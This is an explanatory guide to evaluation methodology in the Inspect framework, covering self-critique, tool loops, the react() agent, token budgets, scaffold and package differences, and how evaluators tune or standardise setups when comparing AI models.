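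The `model` argument lets users choose another model as the critic, and the documentation encourages them to try this. A stronger critic may well find more errors, but the score then measures the combined performance of both models. If a weak model improves because a strong one gave it the answer, the score is weak evidence of what the weak model can do alone.

The critique template can also include fields from the sample's metadata, which an evaluator could use to give the critic a marking guide. But if the metadata contains the worked solution, as in the old GSM8K task, the critic could pass the answer to the model under test.

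On 29 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute fixed a bug that sometimes made `self_critique()` use the wrong model for the critique when one task was run on several models. In older runs of this kind, one model's revised answers may therefore depend on another model's criticism. Runs with a single model should be unaffected. The fix also covered model-graded scorers in some configurations, so both the revision and the grade could be unreliable in an affected run.

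### Does a second look help?

Early work on self-refinement reported that models improved their drafts by criticising and rewriting them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) then argued that models failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The two findings are compatible. A model can often see that an essay is badly organised, but if it made a mistake in a proof because of a misunderstanding, it may have the same misunderstanding when it checks the proof.

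By default, `self_critique()` provides no outside feedback. The critic is the same model, with no new information and no way to run code or look anything up. The 2023 result is therefore a reason to doubt using the solver on reasoning tasks, but it isn't a good forecast for late 2026, because current models are far more capable and many already check their work before answering. That could make their critiques better, but it could also leave less for a second pass to find.

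The effect of `self_critique()` is fairly easy to measure because the draft stays in the conversation as an earlier assistant message, so a custom scorer could grade both the draft and the revision from the same run. Comparing them sample by sample is better than comparing two separate runs, where the drafts would vary by chance.

It also shows changes that don't appear in the average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 150 of 200 drafts are correct. The second pass fixes 15 wrong answers and spoils 9 right ones, so the total rises to 156 and accuracy goes from 75% to 78%. More than a third of the 24 changed verdicts are for the worse, but a tester who saw only the three-point gain might conclude that self-critique is mildly useful and safe. A critique template that pushes the model less to find fault might keep most of the fixes and avoid some of the new errors.

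## Model calls, tools and measured capability: generate() and use_tools()

In most plans, `generate()` calls the model. It sends the conversation, descriptions of the available tools, and any instruction about which tool to use, all taken from the TaskState. It makes only one call if there are no tools. When tools are available, the model may reply with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, and one `generate()` in the plan can then lead to hundreds of model calls.

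### Settings that affect scores

`generate()` takes about forty optional settings, many of which concern connections, caching or features specific to a single provider. Temperature, token limits and reasoning effort probably affect scores most.

Temperature controls randomness on a scale from 0 to 2, according to the UK AI Security Institute's reference. At higher values, answers vary more between runs, so a single run gives a noisier estimate of the model's average score.

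Reasoning can use up most of a reply's `max_tokens` allowance. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some companies that host the model set lower limits, and Epoch AI left those companies out of its test.

`reasoning_effort` has seven levels, from "none" to "max". The default depends on the provider and the model, so two models may do very different amounts of reasoning if an evaluator leaves it unset. Setting it doesn't always work. Epoch AI found that Amazon Bedrock, one host of gpt-oss, did not get the correct setting from the routing service OpenRouter, and the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Comparing token use at each level should reveal a fault like this.

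If the safety classifiers on Anthropic's Claude API refuse a request, the API tries the models listed in `fallback_models` in turn. The score in a capability test would then mix answers from several models.

### One tool call in three modes

UK AISI's *Custom Tools* gives a very small example. The question is "What is 1 + 1?", the target is 2, and the model has a tool called `add`:

```python
solver=[use_tools(add()), generate()],
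scorer=match(numeric=True)
```

The model replies with a request to call `add` with the arguments x = 1 and y = 1, but it doesn't run any Python itself. How Inspect handles the request depends on the `tool_calls` argument of `generate()`. The table assumes that the model makes only one such request.

| Mode | After the request | Messages at the end | Model calls | What `output` holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
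| `"loop"` (default) | Inspect runs `add`, appends the result as a tool message and calls the model again | 4 | 2 | The final answer, such as "1 + 1 = 2" |
| `"single"` | Inspect runs `add`, appends the result and stops | 3 | 1 | The tool request |
| `"none"` | Inspect stops without running `add` | 2 | 1 | The tool request |

In the last two modes, the scorer would look for a 2 in a reply that may contain no text. With `"single"`, it would probably mark the sample incorrect even though the right answer is in the tool message. These modes suit custom solvers, whose own code inspects the request or result and decides whether to call the model again.

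The default loop has no fixed number of rounds and runs until the model replies without a tool call or the sample reaches its message or token limit. If a limit stops the loop partway through, the output can be a tool call.

If a command times out or the model lacks permission to read a file, Inspect reports the error to the model, which can try something else. An unexpected error, such as a lost connection to the container, makes the sample fail. Inspect limits tool output to 16 kilobytes by default, so a model that prints a long file may see only part of it.

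### Choosing the tools

`use_tools()` puts tools into the TaskState and doesn't call the model. Like the prompt-editing solvers, it has to come before `generate()`.

Each use of `use_tools()` replaces the existing tools by default, so this plan leaves the model with Python only:

```python
solver=[use_tools(bash()), use_tools(python()), generate()]
```

Writing `use_tools(python(), append=True)` would keep both tools. A tool can also be lost less visibly if a task's `setup` adds it and the main plan then calls `use_tools()` without `append=True`.

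The `tool_choice` argument controls how the model uses its tools. The default, `"auto"`, lets the model decide. `ToolFunction(name="add")` forces a call to that tool, and `"none"` prevents tool calls. One of UK AISI's examples forces a call to `add`, asks a follow-up question, and then turns tools off with `use_tools(tool_choice="none")` before a second `generate()`. Because that step names no tools, the tool list doesn't change. If a later `use_tools()` adds another tool, it also resets the choice to `"auto"`, unless the call includes `tool_choice=None`.

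Offering a tool with `"auto"`, unlike forcing a tool call, makes the score depend partly on whether the model calls the tool when it needs to.

UK AISI's *Standard Tools* lists Inspect's built-in tools, which include tools for web search, shell commands, Python, text editing and operating a desktop computer. Those that run the model's commands need a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container. The model chooses tools and arguments from their names and descriptions, so rewording a description changes the elicitation, as editing the question would.

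### Where react() takes over

The plain loop works for a sum but is less reliable for a long task. Sometimes a model's message describes a command it is about to run but doesn't include the tool call. `generate()` treats that message as the final answer and stops.

`react()`, Inspect's general-purpose agent, avoids this by giving the model a special `submit()` tool. As UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains, the loop continues until the model calls it. If a reply contains no tool call, the agent adds a message that tells the model to carry on or submit. An author can use `react()` as the task's solver:

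```python
solver=react(tools=[bash(), python()], attempts=3)
```

By default the model can submit once. With `attempts=3`, the task's scorer checks each submission, and Inspect tells the model if it was wrong and lets it try again, up to three submissions in total. The result is a success rate within three tries with feedback, which isn't comparable with a single-try success rate.

`react()` also adds a system prompt with an instruction to reason before acting. Replacing `use_tools()` and `generate()` with `react()` therefore changes both the prompt and the stopping rule, even if the tools stay the same.

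If a long run fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the agent stops by default. An evaluator can instead have it drop about 30% of the conversation, or use compaction, which shortens what the model sees, for example by summarising earlier steps. The full history stays in the agent's records. UK AISI recommends `react()` as the baseline for more complex agents, and warns that it can be surprisingly hard to hand-build an agent that outperforms `react()` across varied tasks.

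### How much scaffolds change results

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, changing only the scaffold (the software that runs the agent) made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A scaffold includes prompts and sampling settings as well as tools, so these figures don't isolate the effect of tools. An Inspect user could isolate that effect better by running a plan with and without its `use_tools()` line, although the version with tools would usually also use more tokens.

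The computer that runs the tools also affects the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource configurations with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Success rates rose as resource limits loosened. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could shut down a container in which the model would otherwise have finished the task.

### How much token budgets change results

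AISI has tested the effect of budgets more systematically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, ranging from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks with one ReAct-style scaffold in Inspect. Each model ran every task ten times. In five runs it learned whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 times, and compaction began when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.

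The table shows the average gain from raising a typical published budget to the larger one in the study.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
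| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These budgets allow fewer calls than their size suggests, because they include input tokens and every call in a tool loop resends the conversation. If a conversation grew by 2,000 tokens per call, 100 calls would use about 10 million tokens.

Gains varied widely between models. On both HLE and FrontierMath, the reported spread was nearly as large as the average gain, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. Gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts the comparison at 1 million tokens instead, and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

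Some of the improvement also comes from repeated guessing. A run counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On HLE, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. The lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use, because someone with a hard exam question usually has no answer key. Feedback is more realistic for a programmer with a good set of tests.

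In cybersecurity, the token budget considerably changes estimated capability. About 8% of the tasks in UK AISI's suite of short hacking exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI reports that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

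The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A single small budget can underestimate both current capability and the rate of progress. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result.

### The same benchmark in different packages

Scores for the same benchmark can also differ between the software packages that run it. Epoch AI compared how four of them present GPQA-Diamond:

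| Package | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | 0.5 |

When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with the gpt-oss model at high reasoning effort, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. With 198 questions, a single run scoring 77% has a standard error of about three points.

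Older models seem to have been more sensitive to evaluation settings. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a published GPQA-Diamond score of 65%, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

Differences in scoring can be much larger. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect with the same nominal settings and 300 examples per benchmark. Scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and up to 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias.

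The packages measured different things under the same benchmark name. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compared the model's probabilities for the full text of each answer, while the Inspect version compared its probabilities for the letters A to D. `multiple_choice()` uses the written reply instead. Li and colleagues don't try to say how much of the gap each cause explains. Their result is a good reason to check the scoring code before attributing a difference to the prompt.

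The API used to connect to a model can also affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of tool use in customer service, between its own API and the standard OpenAI-style one. That is larger than the largest scaffold effect Epoch AI describes for SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator who runs every model through the same generic API may therefore disadvantage some of them.

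### AISI's procedure for question-answer tests

AISI described its approach to these choices while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, explain how it tests models on open-ended questions, with answers of about 100 to 400 words. AISI runs the tests in Inspect and divides the questions into three sets:

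1. The training set supplies the solved examples for few-shot prompts.
2. On the validation set, researchers try out prompts, tools and settings, and choose the best combination for each model.
3. The test set gives the final score with that combination.

In the second and third steps, the model typically answers each question five times, and AISI averages the grades. This measures typical performance under the chosen plan. Taking the best of the five would measure something different, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that it could favor answers that the automated grader happens to score highly.

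The separate test set is there to prevent overfitting. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty plans on 100 validation questions, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with each. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best plan would score around 78% or 79% by luck. In practice the plans share the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. On new questions, the chosen plan would score about 70%.

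AISI tunes each model separately because some respond well to solved examples while others are sensitive to temperature. Ideally, it would repeat this tuning for each kind of user, with only the tools that user would have. In practice, it tunes each model once, with a wide range of techniques, to estimate what a highly skilled user could achieve. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call this a compromise.

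METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, recommended a similar division. It advised evaluators to work on the model's failures using a development set. At test time, they may still repair spurious failures but should count the remaining real ones in the score.

AISI's later elicitation protocol adds more experimental discipline, with instructions to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, avoid data leakage and report negative results as well as positive ones. Without the negative results, other teams could waste time on a technique that had already failed.

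### Tuning each model or fixing one plan

The argument for tuning is strongest when someone must decide whether a model is dangerous. If an untuned model fails a hacking test, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the skill or only needed a better prompt, which an attacker could look for. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends using the strongest credible setup for claims about capability. It reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when its scaffold used compaction. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI advises evaluators to present the score as a lower bound.

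Tuning makes models harder to compare. If an evaluator spends a week tuning for one model and an afternoon for another, the difference in scores partly reflects the difference in effort. Epoch AI also warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks optimising for the test itself. It considers a simple shared scaffold usually sufficient for comparisons.

However, if a shared plan was developed with one company's model, it may also suit that company's later models better than other companies' models. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. That is reasonable for estimating what Codex users can do. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a fixed scaffold for comparing systems from different developers, and this could favour OpenAI's models. A small set of scaffolds chosen in advance, which OpenAI also allows, seems fairer.

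*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK, gives different advice for scoring and generation. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. How far evaluators standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. If they change the plan, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

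Many evaluators could run both a standard setup and one tuned for the model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors do this with a company's preferred setup and publish both scores. In Inspect, this requires two solvers and one unchanged scorer. To keep the tuned scores reasonably comparable, evaluators could also give every model the same number of trial plans and the same token budget for tuning, and publish those figures with the results.
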